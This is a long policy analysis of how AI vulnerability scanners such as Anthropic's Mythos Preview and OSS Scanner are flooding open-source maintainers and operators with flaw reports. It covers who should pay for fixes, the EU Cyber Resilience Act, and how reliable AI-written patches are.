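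The reports resumed in August, and on 15 September Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it and 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Stenberg rated the flaw high severity, the first such rating for curl since 2023.

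The next large batch was much less useful. On 5 November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that a curl maintainer had asked to join. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The patch suggested in the last report would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities, and he said curl might reconsider taking part.

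By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In May, curl's total for its entire history had been 188.

### Thousands reported, hundreds patched

In May Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The company publishes running totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) last updated them on 2 November:

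| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, the number of unpatched flaws tripled even though the patched share doubled. Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week, while the number patched grew by about 23. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports by November, so they had read the reports for most of the unpatched flaws.

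Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches strange. In June he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. In May, Anthropic had offered three explanations: many reports were still within the usual 90-day window, maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system.

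The first explanation no longer accounts for the older reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed many duplicate reports from the November totals, and any unannounced fixes would also lower it. Maintainers may also have decided not to fix some of the flaws, perhaps because they affect code that nobody can normally reach.

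Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Slower reporting gives maintainers some relief, but it leaves users exposed to any attacker who finds the same flaws, and maintainers can't prioritize flaws they don't know about. Reporting serious flaws promptly and holding back minor ones would avoid much of this problem. Anthropic says it considers severity and each project's existing workload.

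Checking the findings was slowing Anthropic down as well. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models had produced more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. OSS Scanner, which the company launched in October, avoids this delay by sending reports that no person has reviewed to projects that agree to receive them, as Kovacs (2026) explains in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. Maintainers get the findings sooner, but they also take on checking that Anthropic would otherwise pay security firms to do.

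In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, an average of fewer than 17 per project (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

### Should finders send fixes?

The best-known argument over vulnerability reports that came without patches involved FFmpeg, the video software in which Mythos Preview later found a 16-year-old flaw. In 2025 Google's AI system Big Sleep reported a vulnerability in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format from a 1995 *Star Wars* game. FFmpeg's volunteers fixed it, but they complained publicly that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find flaws in code people had written as a hobby and then expecting volunteers to fix them. They wanted Google to send patches or money.

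They also objected to Google's disclosure timetable. In July 2025, Google kept its usual 90-day deadline but also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, that it had done so. Google meant the policy to help operators prepare, but it could make volunteers feel rushed.

Google had good reason to report the flaw, because keeping quiet would have left people at risk. Few people play the game now, but an attacker can send a malicious file in its old format to anyone whose program will open it. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* also lists more than 20 years of support for open source. But Google's reports give FFmpeg's volunteers more work, and the company benefits from their repairs because it uses FFmpeg in Chrome. Google was much better placed to write a patch than an unpaid researcher who had stumbled on the same flaw.

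Stenberg asks everyone who reports a flaw in curl to include a patch if they can. Even an imperfect patch helps the team understand the problem, and he thinks one that gets 80 percent of the way is still valuable. He said in October that reports rarely contain fixes, although several of OSS Scanner's did. A few of its patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix.

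A patch may save maintainers less time than it seems to. If Stenberg is right that most of the work is deciding whether a flaw is real and how much it matters, curl's team still has to do most of that work when a report includes a patch, and also has to review the patch. In other projects, the repair may be the hard part, especially if it changes the program's design.

If patches were compulsory, someone who found a flaw but didn't know the code well enough to repair it might tell nobody, or publish it. It would make more sense to expect patches from companies such as Google and Anthropic, which have engineers and models to write them, and to keep accepting reports without patches from everyone else. Those companies could also supply a short explanation written by a person, a working demonstration and a test, which Stenberg's team would otherwise have to write.

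### Who should pay

#### Companies that use the code

Commercial users benefit most from repairs, and they can afford to pay for them. Because they can get the fixes for free, maintainers have to sell something else. Stenberg's business sells support, gives its customers early warning of serious flaws, and sells access to "Rock-solid curl", a set of older versions with newer security fixes added. Three such releases in September 2026 contained more than a hundred patches in total, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 September. A company that can't easily move to the latest version has a reason to pay for this access whether or not other companies do.

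But this works best for a famous program whose lead developer can run a business. Most projects have neither the fame nor such a developer, and companies often discover which code they depend on only when it fails. OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, received about $2,000 a year in donations before researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. Technology companies then pledged more than $3 million to support it and similar projects. In *The Pressure*, Stenberg admits he is jealous of projects that "shipped a horrible bug" and then got funding and full-time engineers.

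#### Vendors under the Cyber Resilience Act

From December 2027, the CRA will make some free-riding illegal. A vendor that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, even an open-source one, must report it to the component's maintainer. If the vendor changes the code to fix its own product, it must also share the change with the maintainer where appropriate.

In the example above, this would help if one of the 100 companies sold a product containing the library. That company would have to make the repair for its own product anyway, and the other 99 would benefit once the maintainer accepted the code. The company would benefit too, since it would no longer have to add its private patch to every new version.

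The duty doesn't require vendors to pay maintainers, though, and it could increase the maintainers' work. If fifty vendors scan the same version of curl with similar models, all fifty may have to report the same flaw, and several may send different patches for it. A vendor can also comply by removing the component, in which case it has no patch to share. The act would work better if vendors pooled their scans and agreed on one engineer to submit each fix to the project.

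The CRA puts no duties on volunteers who publish code without trying to make money from it. It classes organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, such as foundations, as "stewards". Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face a vendor's full duties or any fines. The act also lets the European Commission set up voluntary programmes for attesting the security of open-source software. Vendors need to check their components anyway, so they might pay for these attestations, which would give projects something else to sell.

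#### AI developers

AI has made finding flaws so cheap that most of the cost now falls on whoever receives the findings. In his October talk, Stenberg cited figures from the security company Contrast Security for a scan of a business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in staff time, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

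The developers have put up some money already:

| Announced in 2026 | Funder | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | $12.5 million in grants | Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation |
| April | Anthropic | $2.5 million in donations | The same two programmes |
| April | Anthropic | $1.5 million in donations | Apache Software Foundation |
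| April | Anthropic | Up to $100 million in credits | Project Glasswing participants |
| August | Anthropic | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help maintainers secure their projects |

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that runs Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, announced the March grants. AWS contributed $2.5 million and expects the money to fund tools, automation and training that help projects fix flaws faster. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used projects, is spending the donation it received on infrastructure such as build systems and security processes. According to TNW (2026), the August credits will go to patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work, and redesigning software to prevent whole classes of attack.

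These sums are small for the number of projects involved. Split equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November, the $12.5 million would give each about $18,000, enough for a month or two of an experienced engineer's time. The credits are worth at least eight times as much as the cash, but a maintainer can't use them to pay a colleague or take unpaid leave from another job.

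Paying people to assess the reports would be affordable. If each report takes between two hours and two working days to assess, at $150 an hour, assessing all 5,087 of Anthropic's reports would cost between $1.5 million and $12.2 million. Even the higher figure is about an eighth of the face value of the credits the company set aside for Glasswing, although credits cost Anthropic less than their face value to provide.

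The usual argument for making whoever causes harm pay for it fits AI vulnerability reports imperfectly. Unlike a factory's smoke, which only does harm, a sound report warns people about a danger that already existed. If an AI developer had to pay a fee for every report, it might scan less or keep its findings to itself, while attackers kept searching with models that anyone can download. The fee also wouldn't cover most of the work that AI creates for maintainers, because other people use the models too. For example, most of the reports in curl's queue in early September came from the security company Aisle.

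A fixed yearly contribution, perhaps based on revenue from AI models, would avoid penalising developers for reporting flaws. It wouldn't discourage careless reports, so maintainers would still need the right to refuse them. Competition makes a voluntary contribution difficult, since a developer that pays more than its rivals gets software no more secure than theirs. The March grants show that seven organisations can coordinate on modest funding. A much larger contribution would probably need a law.

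#### Governments

Governments can make everyone contribute through taxes, which solves the free-riding problem inside one country. Germany's publicly owned Sovereign Tech Agency had committed more than €20 million to about 60 open-source projects by the end of 2024. It pays for maintenance, which companies often neglect because it produces no new features.

Attacks on PHP in October 2026 gave supporters of public funding a vivid example. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, reports that many websites went down in one week and that PHP runs nearly 70 percent of the web. By late November, a Politico Europe journalist was asking whether the recent outages would finally bring better funding (*Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?*,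 Slashdot, 2026).

However, governments can free-ride on one another. German money spent on curl protects American hospitals just as well as German ones. Public grants can also take many months to arrange, while a serious flaw may need a fix within a week. Grants are therefore better suited to paying maintainers' salaries for several years, particularly on projects no vendor will adopt, than to buying individual repairs.

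### Can money produce reviewers people trust?

A new engineer can't safely approve changes to a large program on the first day. Other maintainers first have to know that the engineer understands the code and won't abuse access to it. In 2024 an engineer discovered that somebody using the name Jia Tan had hidden a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used across Linux. Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of xz's overworked volunteer maintainer. A project that rushed to give new recruits authority because it had grant money to spend would run the same risk.

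Paying contributors can also stop making sense for a project. In *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, Gooding (2026) reports that ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, ended its paid contributor programme in November. Gooding also describes other projects tightening their rules for contributors because AI-generated code is straining maintainers. Payments may worsen the shortage of reviewers if they attract more code to review.

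These are good reasons to be careful about whom to pay first. Many already trusted contributors do this work in the evenings, and paying them could free up more hours immediately. For example, an Alpha-Omega grant has paid Seth Larson to work on the security of the programming language Python. According to Pulse 2.0's *Linux Foundation*, Alpha-Omega had distributed more than $20 million in over 70 grants by March. That averages somewhat under $300,000 per grant.

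New recruits can do work that needs less trust than approving patches, such as reproducing reported flaws, removing duplicate reports, finding out which versions a flaw affects and drafting advisories. Existing maintainers would still make the final decisions. A recruit who does this work well for a year or two may earn the right to approve patches if the funding lasts that long, but a one-year grant could end just as the recruit becomes useful.

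Some maintainers won't want the money, because they like their current jobs or don't want a hobby to become work. Funding can't help their projects much unless they are willing to share control with someone else.

### Depending on AI developers

The companies paying for help also sell the tools that create much of the need for it. A comment on Schneier's June post mentioned a blogger who asked why Anthropic didn't attach patches to its reports and thought this looked like "pressure to pay for protection". That is harsh, since Anthropic scans projects for free, but a project that relied on free scans or credits would be in trouble if the company withdrew them or began to charge.

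A donor could also influence what gets repaired. AI developers have an interest in showing that automated tools work, so they may prefer to fund another scanner rather than a year of redesigning old code. Maintainers may hesitate to criticise a company that pays them. Stenberg did not hesitate to call the excitement over Mythos "primarily marketing" after the model's scan of curl reported five confirmed vulnerabilities and his team accepted only one. But curl has other sources of income, and a project with a single donor might have been more reluctant to criticise.

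The March grants go through a foundation, which reduces the power of any one company. The donors still share an interest, though, because all seven develop or sell AI tools. Contributions from banks, hospitals and governments would help counter that interest. It would also help if donors committed cash for several years, couldn't take it back over a bad review, and left maintainers free to choose which tools to use, if any.

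If projects refused the money on principle, most would still receive the reports but have nobody to handle them. A small project with no income and many unfixed flaws already depends on AI developers, because they decide when to scan its code and what to report, which determines how its volunteers spend their free time.

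## Is the obstacle weak incentives or too few people to do the work?

Liability, fines and insurance discounts give a firm more reason to fix flaws, but they get more flaws fixed only if the firm could fix more than it does now. If its engineers already have all the work they can handle, a penalty mostly changes which flaws they fix first.

A firm fixes either the number of flaws it considers worth fixing or the number its staff can handle, whichever is smaller. Suppose 100 confirmed flaws arrive each month at a firm whose engineers can fix 40:

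| Situation | Flaws the firm considers worth fixing | Flaws its staff can fix | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| Modest penalty | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Heavy penalty | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Heavy penalty, after hiring | 90 | 70 | 70 |

The modest penalty gets 15 more flaws fixed, but the heavy one adds no further fixes until the firm hires more engineers. Before then, the heavy penalty could still reduce harm if it were larger for more dangerous flaws, because fixing the 40 most dangerous flaws prevents more harm than fixing the 40 easiest. A flat fine for every unfixed flaw would push the engineers towards the easy ones.

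Both explanations can be true of the same firm. If managers saw little reason to pay for patching in 2024, they hired few people to do it, and the firm is short of staff in 2026 because its incentives used to be weak. In an April comment on Bruce Schneier's blog, a reader called otto complained of both problems, writing that their organisation couldn't install fixes as fast as people were finding flaws and that "the suits don't see the risk".

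### Operators were already falling behind

In 2025, organisations fully fixed a smaller share of KEV flaws than the year before and took longer to do it, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). The median organisation also had 50 percent more of these flaws to deal with. The Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) is an annual analysis of thousands of security incidents by Verizon, the American telecoms company. CyberScoop reports that the study covered more than 13,000 organisations and that the earlier median was 11 flaws, so the new one is about 16.

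Sixteen flaws in a year can be a lot of work, because each one can affect thousands of machines. AI can't explain much of the decline, since the data predate the latest frontier models, according to Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Operators were therefore already falling behind before Mythos Preview existed.

The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion patching records for this research. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes what they contain. Qualys counts instances, so the same flaw on 500 machines counts 500 times. The table combines its published figures with the totals that follow from them:

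| KEV flaws in Qualys's records | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Share still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
| Instances still open after 28 days | About 80 million | About 184 million |
| Instances closed within 28 days | About 216 million | About 343 million |
| Median time from detection to closure | 9 days | 9 days |

The workload grew by 78 percent while the median closure time stayed the same. The median doesn't show whether operators kept up because, as Sistany points out, it covers only the items that somebody closed. A team can take nine days over each flaw it closes and still close a smaller share of them. The share of instances still open after four weeks rose from 27 percent in 2024 to about 35 percent in 2025, and with the larger workload, the number still open more than doubled.

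Verizon's median of 43 days for a full fix is much longer, probably because that requires patching every affected machine. Most machines may be easy to patch, but one old server can delay completion.

Abbasi concludes that no incremental investment in staff, tools or processes can close the gap. The DBIR suggested that the data might reveal a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on the speed of any process in which people have to check and approve each change. Qualys sells an automated alternative, so it benefits if customers believe this.

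Qualys's numbers fit a limit on how fast operators can make repairs better than a limit on how many they can make. Operators closed about 59 percent more instances within 28 days in 2025 than in 2024. The total was about 38 million four years earlier and has since grown ninefold. Some of that growth may come from Qualys monitoring more machines, and one automatic update can close thousands of instances with very little work. Still, operators as a group were not stuck at a fixed number of repairs.

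They also patched many instances before CISA told anyone to. In 2025 they patched 63.7 million before CISA added the flaws to its KEV catalogue, 30 percent more than in 2024. But the workload grew faster, so the share they patched early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent.

*Security Stagflation*, by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit organisation, takes a gloomier view. It compares the situation to an economy in which prices rise while output stagnates. Reports multiply, but the people who handle them don't become more productive, and demand for their time exceeds supply at any price that buyers can afford. This describes curl, which closed its bounty programme, better than it describes the companies in Qualys's records. Those companies' output did grow, though too slowly, and the records don't show whether managers were unable or unwilling to hire more people.

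### What security managers say

Chainguard, which sells hardened open-source components, commissioned a survey that asked managers more directly. In September, Wakefield Research questioned 1,300 security leaders in nine markets, most of them at companies with at least 500 employees. Chainguard announced the results in October in *Nine in Ten Security Leaders Say AI Attacks Have Changed Their Job* (2026).

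According to Hinton, 66 percent of respondents at companies with revenues of $1 billion or more said their organisations knowingly left high- or critical-severity flaws open at least sometimes, compared with 27 percent at companies with revenues under $250 million.

This doesn't prove that large companies are worse at patching, because a company that runs 10,000 programs is much more likely to have left at least one serious flaw open than a company that runs 50. The word "knowingly" also matters, since a firm that never scans its machines can't knowingly leave a flaw open. Chainguard suggests another reason, that large companies more often have formal risk programmes in which somebody decides to accept a risk and records the decision.

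At the largest companies, 46 percent of managers said that revenue-generating work takes priority over patching, compared with 26 percent at smaller ones. Managers at smaller companies more often reported trouble testing patches before installing them (59 percent, compared with 45 percent at the largest). Poireault (2026), in *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*, likewise reports that large companies blamed business priorities and disruption to operations.

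So incentives seem to matter more at large companies and capacity more at small ones. Among the largest companies, 48 percent cited disruption, which could support either explanation. A bank that delays a patch because installing it would stop payments for an hour may be neglecting its customers' security, or it may be right that the outage would hurt them more than the delay would.

Money seems less scarce than one might expect. Seventy percent of respondents said it was easy to get a budget for defending against AI-driven threats, and 39 percent had bought tools they hadn't rolled out. But getting a budget for new AI defences doesn't mean they could get one for patching staff, and the tools may be unused because nobody has time to install them.

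Chainguard has a commercial interest in the answers, because it recommends that companies stop shipping vulnerabilities and sells components meant to help them do that. A finding that companies leave flaws open is good for its business, whatever their reasons. The difference between large and small companies is less obviously useful to it.

A survey for Checkmarx, which sells code-testing tools, found similar pressure inside companies that write software. Nearly all the security chiefs surveyed had felt pressure to suppress or delay compliance-related security issues in code, especially when a business deadline was close (Palmer, 2026, *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs*). More engineers wouldn't help much if managers had them write new features instead.

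Other companies get stuck before anyone decides whether to fix a flaw. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved findings that nobody had verified, while their backlogs grew. These companies may lack people to check the findings, or they may prefer not to spend money on checking.

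Old backlogs are also easy to misinterpret. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Detectify examined 1,293 firms and found that between 86 and 97 percent of their open critical and high flaws were more than 90 days old. This doesn't necessarily show widespread neglect, because a firm that fixes most flaws within days will also have an old backlog, as the flaws it fixes drop out of the count. If it receives ten flaws a month, fixes nine in the first week and never fixes the tenth, then after two years nearly all of its open flaws will be old. The figure does suggest that many flaws stay open because firms have decided to leave them, can't fix them or have forgotten them, rather than because their turn hasn't come.

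### Firms that expected attackers to ignore them

Some organisations have spent so little on security for so long that they couldn't respond quickly even if their incentives improved. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these "trailing-edge organizations". They depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches promptly. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication.

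Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. Attacks used to need skilled people at almost every step, and vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled attackers. A small manufacturer with nothing especially valuable to steal could expect criminals to go after somebody else. It also rarely had to pay for the harm a leak did to its customers.

AI makes the gamble worse because it reduces the cost of each attack, so criminals can profit from targets that weren't worth attacking before. The gamble on patching was already getting worse. Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31 percent of breaches and by abusing login details in 13 percent. The two shares were nearly equal in the previous year's report.

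A higher chance of attack makes more fixes worthwhile for an operator, as it does in the vendor's decision rule from earlier. But a firm that has put off maintenance for ten years can't catch up within a month of deciding to. It may not have a list of its machines, and some of its programs may run only on an operating system that no longer gets updates. Murphy and Stone expect many such firms to invest only after attacks have done them substantial damage, which would be too late to protect customers whose records leaked in the first attack.

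Liability could make these firms act sooner, but they would need time to comply. A law that took effect next month would mostly raise the price of contractors. The CRA gives vendors three years before its main duties apply, which is long enough to hire engineers and repair old products.

### Help that firms can buy quickly

Bank of America's 1,000 contractors are the best evidence that money can quickly get more patches installed. If each one works full time and costs $100 an hour, the bank is spending about $200 million a year. A big bank can afford that, but a rural hospital may not be able to afford even one contractor.

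Hiring that works for one bank may not work for all of them at once. If every large company hires 1,000 people from the same pool, wages rise and smaller organisations lose workers. The total amount of patching then rises by much less than you would expect from the number of people hired. Over a few years, higher pay should attract more people to the work and lead companies to train them.

Extra workers can also install patches too quickly. Contractors can patch 5,000 machines overnight, but they may not know which of those machines runs a payment system that the patch will break. If hurried patching did cause November's outages, it disrupted some of the richest companies in the world even though they had some warning. Hendrix and Faler note that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in May to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave".

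#### AI-written patches

AI could help with a shortage of engineers by writing patches, but those patches may be faulty even when they pass the available tests. Sistany notes that some research systems produce plausible patches for more than 80 percent of the flaws in benchmarks. A patch counts as plausible if it stops the original attack and passes the program's existing tests, so it may still break something that nobody wrote a test for or leave another way to attack the same flaw.

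The password-manager company 1Password applied a stricter standard to harder flaws. For *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), its researchers chose six serious, recent open-source flaws, including ones in Linux and Chrome, whose fixes required changes in several places. They gave two models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, varying amounts of correct and incorrect guidance and collected 6,480 patches. In an interview with Bressers, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026), Hoodlet, one of the researchers, explains that they chose recent flaws because a model may have seen the published fix for an older one in its training data. That would make the model look better at repair than it is. The team also threw out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

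| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other problems | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67 percent. With only correct guidance the rate was 31 percent, and with incorrect guidance it was 15 percent. More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile. In one program, a dangerous component evaluated whatever text users sent it. Both models often wrote patches to filter out harmful characters, but an attacker might find characters that the filter missed. The right repair was to replace the component with a restricted one.

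The test doesn't show that AI is bad at patching in general. The researchers deliberately picked difficult flaws, and the results varied widely from one flaw to the next. After publication, critics said the limits on tools and spending might have held the models back. Newer models may already do better.

Even at these success rates, generating patches costs very little. An attempt cost $2.11 with one model and $2.81 with the other, so a clean patch cost about $8 to $11. Checking them could cost far more. If an engineer paid $150 an hour spends two hours on each patch, and about one in four is good, finding a good patch costs about $1,150 in staff time. Automated tests could reject many bad patches first. Anthropic told 1Password that checks should involve running the patched program, rather than just reading the code, and that experts should remain the final reviewers for now.

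#### Fixes that never reach users

Some flaws stay open after an engineer has written a good patch. Open-source maintainers usually fix a flaw first in the main copy of the code, where they are preparing the next version. They then have to copy the fix into the older versions that people are using, which is called backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviewed a researcher at Orca Security who looks for projects that have missed this step. The researcher says his scans have found thousands of missing backports, some of them for serious flaws in popular projects.

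An attacker can read the fix in the project's public history and exploit the flaw against everyone running the released version. Nisimi says the maintainers usually know they are fixing a vulnerability, since the commit message often refers to a security advisory. They miss the backport because it takes manual work and only they know which versions they still support. Small teams focus on new features, and some build an automatic backporting system but forget to use it.

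This is among the cheapest capacity problems to solve. The project already has a patch and someone who understands it, so it mainly needs working automation and a person to check the result before each release. A company that depends on the project could pay for both without finding anyone to write a new patch. Backporting is harder if the old version differs so much from the new one that an engineer has to rewrite the patch.

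### What money can buy, and how soon

The time it takes to add capacity depends on what is missing. These are rough estimates:

| What is missing | What money can buy | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| People to install patches | Contractors and automatic updates | Months |
| Backports of existing fixes | Automation and someone to run it | Months |
| A safe place to test patches | Copies of live systems | Months to a year |
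| Reviewers who know the code | Salaries and training | Years |
| Old programs that still get updates | Replacement systems | Years |
| Permission to change a vendor's code | Nothing, unless the vendor or the law allows it | Unclear |
| A way to update a device built without one | Isolation or a new device, but no patch | Weeks to years |

Another reader of Schneier's blog works on a team that pays $100,000 for each licence for its compiler, the program that turns code into working software. The team has fewer licences than developers, so it can't let AI agents build and test patches freely. Its employer could quickly fix this by buying more licences if it thought the extra patches were worth the money.

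#### Getting more from the same reviewers

Finding or training reviewers who know a program well takes a long time. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI moves the shortage from finding flaws to checking reports, reviewing patches and releasing them. They recommend measuring, among other things, accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, which a project could improve without hiring anyone.

Suppose a project's reviewers have 80 hours a week between them and each fix takes four hours to review. They can approve 20 fixes a week. Sending them twice as many reports doesn't raise that number, and may lower it if they have to read the extra ones. But if every report came with a reliable demonstration, a tested patch and a short explanation, and this cut the review to two hours, the same people could approve 40.

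Bounties could pay for this preparation. Google paid outside researchers more than $17 million in 2025, over 40 percent more than in 2024, and has since changed its Android and Chrome rewards to favour the reports most useful to it. Pesoli and colleagues expect mature programmes to pay less for unproven suspicions and more for reports that include tests and repair guidance. Bounties would then increase the capacity to handle vulnerabilities as well as reward their discovery.

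Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, including flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It could handle that many because it had connected the AI search to its existing systems for testing code, removing duplicates, tracking bugs, checking patches and releasing updates. A vendor without such systems could rent the same model right away but would need much longer to build them. A heavy fine might therefore produce quick results at a vendor that already has these systems and very few at one that doesn't.

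#### Letting customers patch for themselves

If a vendor is slow to write a patch, a customer with good engineers might prefer to write its own. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay published on the blog Schneier on Security in April 2026, imagines networks in which AI agents continually find and patch flaws in the software an organisation runs. Software licences would have to change first, because vendors control when customers get security patches.

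A bank with the money, engineers and incentive to fix a flaw in a commercial program still can't do so if it has no right to change the code. It often doesn't have the source code either, and Schneier expects patching to be harder for AI when it works outside the vendor's own development process. Users of open-source software have both the code and permission to change it.

Vendors have good reasons to object. A customer's patch could clash with the next official update, and if the program failed, the vendor and customer would argue over who was responsible. 1Password's results suggest that many customers would also get the patch wrong. A right to patch would therefore mainly help large operators that can test their own repairs, or groups of smaller ones that hire a specialist together. The law could limit the right to cases where the vendor has missed a deadline or stopped supporting the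 product, since those customers have no official patch to wait for.

#### Devices that can't take updates

Many cheap internet-connected devices have no security team behind them, and some have no way to install a patch, so fines and grants can't get those devices patched. Schneier cites cameras and refrigerators as examples of connected devices with especially weak software, and notes that power grids and chemical plants often run old software.

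The owner of a flawed device can still disconnect it, put it on a separate network or filter the traffic that reaches it. Schneier suggests that AI could watch that traffic and block attacks before they reach the faulty program. These measures leave the flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. They suit a factory with an IT department better than a family with an old baby monitor, which will probably stay online until it breaks.

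Replacing the device removes the flaw. A new camera might cost $50, but replacing a chemical plant's control system could stop production for weeks. Incentives can do more for future devices. A manufacturer that expects to pay for harm, or to lose access to the European market, has good reason to make its next model updatable.

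## Does fixing more flaws reduce attacks?

Extra engineers and contractors are worth paying for only if the flaws they fix would otherwise have led to attacks. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), argued that many would not have. If a program has very many flaws, attackers will probably never find the one a researcher reports. But a patch shows them where the flaw is, and they can then attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

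### What a patch gives away

Rescorla imagines a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw in a popular program. If she reports it, the vendor releases a patch, and attackers go after the machines that don't have it yet. If she says nothing, there may never be an attack. But if attackers find the flaw themselves, they exploit it in secret until somebody notices. The vendor then releases a patch, and the same public attacks follow. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected harm only when

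*r × (H + U) > U*

Here *r* is the chance that attackers rediscover the flaw, *H* is the harm from hidden attacks before anyone else knows about it, and *U* is the harm to unpatched users once the patch is out. With invented numbers of break-ins, the condition works out like this:

| Situation | Hidden break-ins (*H*) | Break-ins after the patch (*U*) | Reporting pays if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
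| Starting point | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Users install patches faster | 200 | 50 | 20% |
| Attackers learn more from patches | 200 | 200 | 50% |

AI has made the outcome in the last row more likely. Models can turn some patches into exploits within hours, and Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 built attacks on six versions of Firefox from information that was public on the day each version was released. Automatic updates make that outcome less likely. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates took 27 days to patch half the machines, while manual updates took 41.

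Rescorla expected *H* to be fairly small, because attackers who use a flaw widely will eventually hit a machine whose owner is watching. He cites an estimate that others learn of the flaw after about a month. In the older measurement, zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average. This suggests that hidden attacks can do much more damage than he assumed, which strengthens the case for reporting.

Rescorla's argument also doesn't apply to every repair. He accepts that if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a patch helps users immediately and those attackers learn nothing new from it. And if a vendor fixes a flaw before a product's first release, no customer is running the faulty version. A fix in a new version can still reveal a flaw in older ones, but his objection is much weaker against a duty to fix flaws before release than against a duty to patch obscure flaws in products already in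 use.

Keeping quiet about flaws is also risky, because attackers may search where researchers don't. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose which systems to examine. Closed systems, whose owners hide how they work, take more effort to examine than open ones. Attackers usually expect a bigger reward than honest researchers do, so they are more willing to make that effort. In the model, with enough hackers, attackers are therefore more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. This makes it risky to assume that an unreported flaw will stay unknown, but it doesn't show that publishing every flaw is safe, because the model is about hiding how a whole system works.

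### Six flaws or six thousand

The chance that attackers find a particular flaw depends partly on how many others they could find instead. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, recall Bruce Schneier's question of whether flaws are sparse or dense, and illustrate it with programs that have 6 flaws and 6,000. Suppose attackers have a 5 percent chance each year of finding any given flaw, and that finding one doesn't affect their chance of finding another. The chance that they find at least one of *N* flaws is then 1 − 0.95^*N*:

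| Flaws in the program | Chance that attackers find at least one | Average number they find |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26.5% | 0.3 |
| 5, after one fix | 22.6% | 0.25 |
| 6,000 | Almost 100% | 300 |
| 3,000, after 3,000 fixes | Almost 100% | 150 |

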